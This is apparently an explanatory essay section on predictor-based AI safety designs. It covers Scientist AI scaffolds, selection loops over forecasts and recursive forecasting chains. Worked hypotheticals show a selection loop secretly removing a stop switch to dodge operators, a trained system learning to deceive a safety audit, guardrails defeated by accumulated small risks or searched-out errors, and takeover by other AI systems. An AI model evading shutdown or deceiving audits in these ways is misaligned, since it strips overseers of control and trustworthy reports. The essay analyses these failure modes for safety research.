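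In the 2026 paper, the scaffold is the code around the predictor. It may use predicted consequences only under explicit rules that people can audit. For example, it can veto an output or prefer one with a lower predicted risk of harm. It can also compare outputs by how well they fit the existing data. The rule "Choose the plan with the highest forecast wealth in 2050" is neither among the paper's examples of acceptable rules nor forbidden. According to the paper, its guarantees do not preclude using the predictor in an agentic system, and the safety of such systems is left to later work.

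*AI Safety* (2026) describes such a system. The scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions such as installing a software update, and the predictor forecasts the consequences. The paper recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

The scaffold may also have to choose between forecasts. Suppose that if the system publishes a 5% chance of a bank failing, customers stay calm and the chance is 5%, but if it publishes 90%, they withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. Either forecast would be accurate if published. The 2026 paper would let the scaffold prefer the safer one. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) instead proposes reporting a set of answers. If a scaffold chose whichever forecast led to the highest profit in ten years, publishing a forecast would become one more action in a selection loop.

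### Can the surrounding code bring the danger back?

Critics of the 2025 proposal argued online that a predictor and the way people use it can together form an agent, even if neither is one alone. Someone might ask how to cure cancer and receive a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. Or an engineer might ask the predictor what code to put into a robot and install the code it gives.

One defender of predictors replied that acting on a forecast doesn't make the forecaster an agent. A dangerous agent chooses its outputs to cause a certain outcome, so it changes them when people try to prevent that outcome. By contrast, an honest predictor's answers depend only on what is true. The defender accepted that code connecting the predictor to the world in a feedback loop could easily create a dangerous agent.

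That concession matters because a selection loop does adjust to people's countermeasures. Suppose the operators in the stop-switch example promise to replace the switch immediately if they find it missing. Over 100 steps, removing it openly then has a forecast of 629, which is worse than leaving it alone. But if removing it secretly takes 20 off the forecast and carries a 5% chance of immediate discovery, the forecast is about 962. The loop therefore removes the switch secretly, even though the predictor has only forecast accurately how the operators would respond.

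*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* responds to a similar worry by separating the part that acts from the part that has to remain honest. It recommends putting any agency in audited code or human decisions, so that the system's goals are explicit instead of hidden in a neural network. It also recommends not training the predictor on the results of its own actions, since that would reintroduce the pressure the design is meant to exclude.

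This is an advantage, because an auditor can read the target in the code and object to it. But the auditor can't tell from "maximize wealth in 2050" which actions will have the highest forecast, so most of the protection has to come from the guardrail. The paper's examples of harms to specify include humans losing the ability to shut the system down and an excessive concentration of resources. An honest predictor would warn of both if the designers had thought to include them.

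Even an accurate guardrail can let risk build up over repeated choices. Suppose it allows any action that adds less than 0.1 to the log-odds of a harm, which multiplies the odds by less than about 1.11. If a workshop makes 50 purchases that each add 0.09, and the effects add up, they multiply the odds by 90. A risk of 0.1% becomes about 8.3%, even though the guardrail allowed every purchase. The paper acknowledges that small risks may accumulate this way, and suggests dividing a fixed risk budget among all the decisions in a limited period.

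Searching for plans also undermines the argument that dangerous mistakes have to be coordinated, because a search can find and select isolated errors. Suppose the predictor wrongly clears one harmful plan in 10,000, with no pattern to its errors. A single harmful plan will almost certainly be rejected, but if a loop evaluates a million of them, about 100 will pass, and the loop will choose one of those if it has the highest forecast.

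### Recursive forecasting

Scientist AI is supposed to have no stake in the future, but other forecasters may have a very short-term one. *Recursive forecasting*, a post by Arun from Redwood Research, considers an AI model that cares only about rewards that arrive soon after it answers. In the example, the model forecasts well up to a month ahead but gives polished, unreliable answers about an election three months away. During training, its developers could check only the forecasts that resolved within about a month, and they graded longer ones by how good the answers looked at the time.

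Arun proposes replacing the distant forecast with a chain of short ones:

1. On 7 August, the model predicts what it will forecast on 7 September.
2. On 7 September, it predicts what it will forecast on 7 October. The developers use this answer to score the August one.
3. On 7 October, it forecasts the election, and the developers use this to score the September answer. The result on 7 November then determines the score for October.

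For example, suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of winning if she leads in October and a 20% chance if she trails. If a debate in late August goes well, she has an 80% chance of leading in October, so the best September forecast is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. If the debate goes badly, she has only a 30% chance of leading, and the best September forecast is 41%. If the debate has a 60% chance of going well, the best August forecast before the debate is 0.6 × 76% + 0.4 × 41% = 62%.

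This is also her overall chance of winning in November. If the penalty is the squared error, the model does best by giving the average of the forecasts it might make a month later, so the chain carries information about the result back to August. Arun compares this to temporal difference learning, a family of training methods that correct each estimate of long-run reward using the next estimate. Q-learning, which trained the simulated news recommender, is one of these methods.

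Each forecaster in the chain is rewarded within a month, but the August forecast is still about November. If the candidate's team uses the August forecasts to decide how to campaign, it will choose whatever most improves her chances three months later. A chain of 300 monthly forecasts would reach 25 years ahead. A selection loop that maximized the first forecast could then favour any resource that proved useful within those 25 years, just as if the model had forecast the distant outcome directly.

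Using the chain to compare actions also brings back a problem found in decision markets. The election result tests only the forecast for the option the team chooses, so the model might gain by steering that choice.

The method needs a reliable final check. Without one, the model could give any answers that agree with each other. If other AI systems might control the rewards by the time of that check, the model has an incentive to predict whatever those systems would reward. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for questions that should resolve well before any such takeover. The model must also expect its developers to carry out the whole procedure.

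Errors can accumulate along the chain. If the model adds three percentage points at every link, on top of the bias already in the later forecast it is predicting, the August forecast is nine points too high, at 71% instead of 62%. Training on the gap between successive forecasts should reduce this bias, because part of the bias shows up in each gap.

Forecasts can also cause what they predict. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a model whether their competitors will stay cautious. The model predicts a race, each company speeds up in response, and the forecast comes true.

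Arun expects the method to become much less reliable when people optimize against its forecasts. For example, developers might train another AI system to maximize the forecast that it will look safe in a later audit. That system could learn to deceive the audit, and an accurate chain of forecasts would reward it for doing so. A selection loop that searches many possible actions for the one with the best forecast audit result applies the same kind of pressure.
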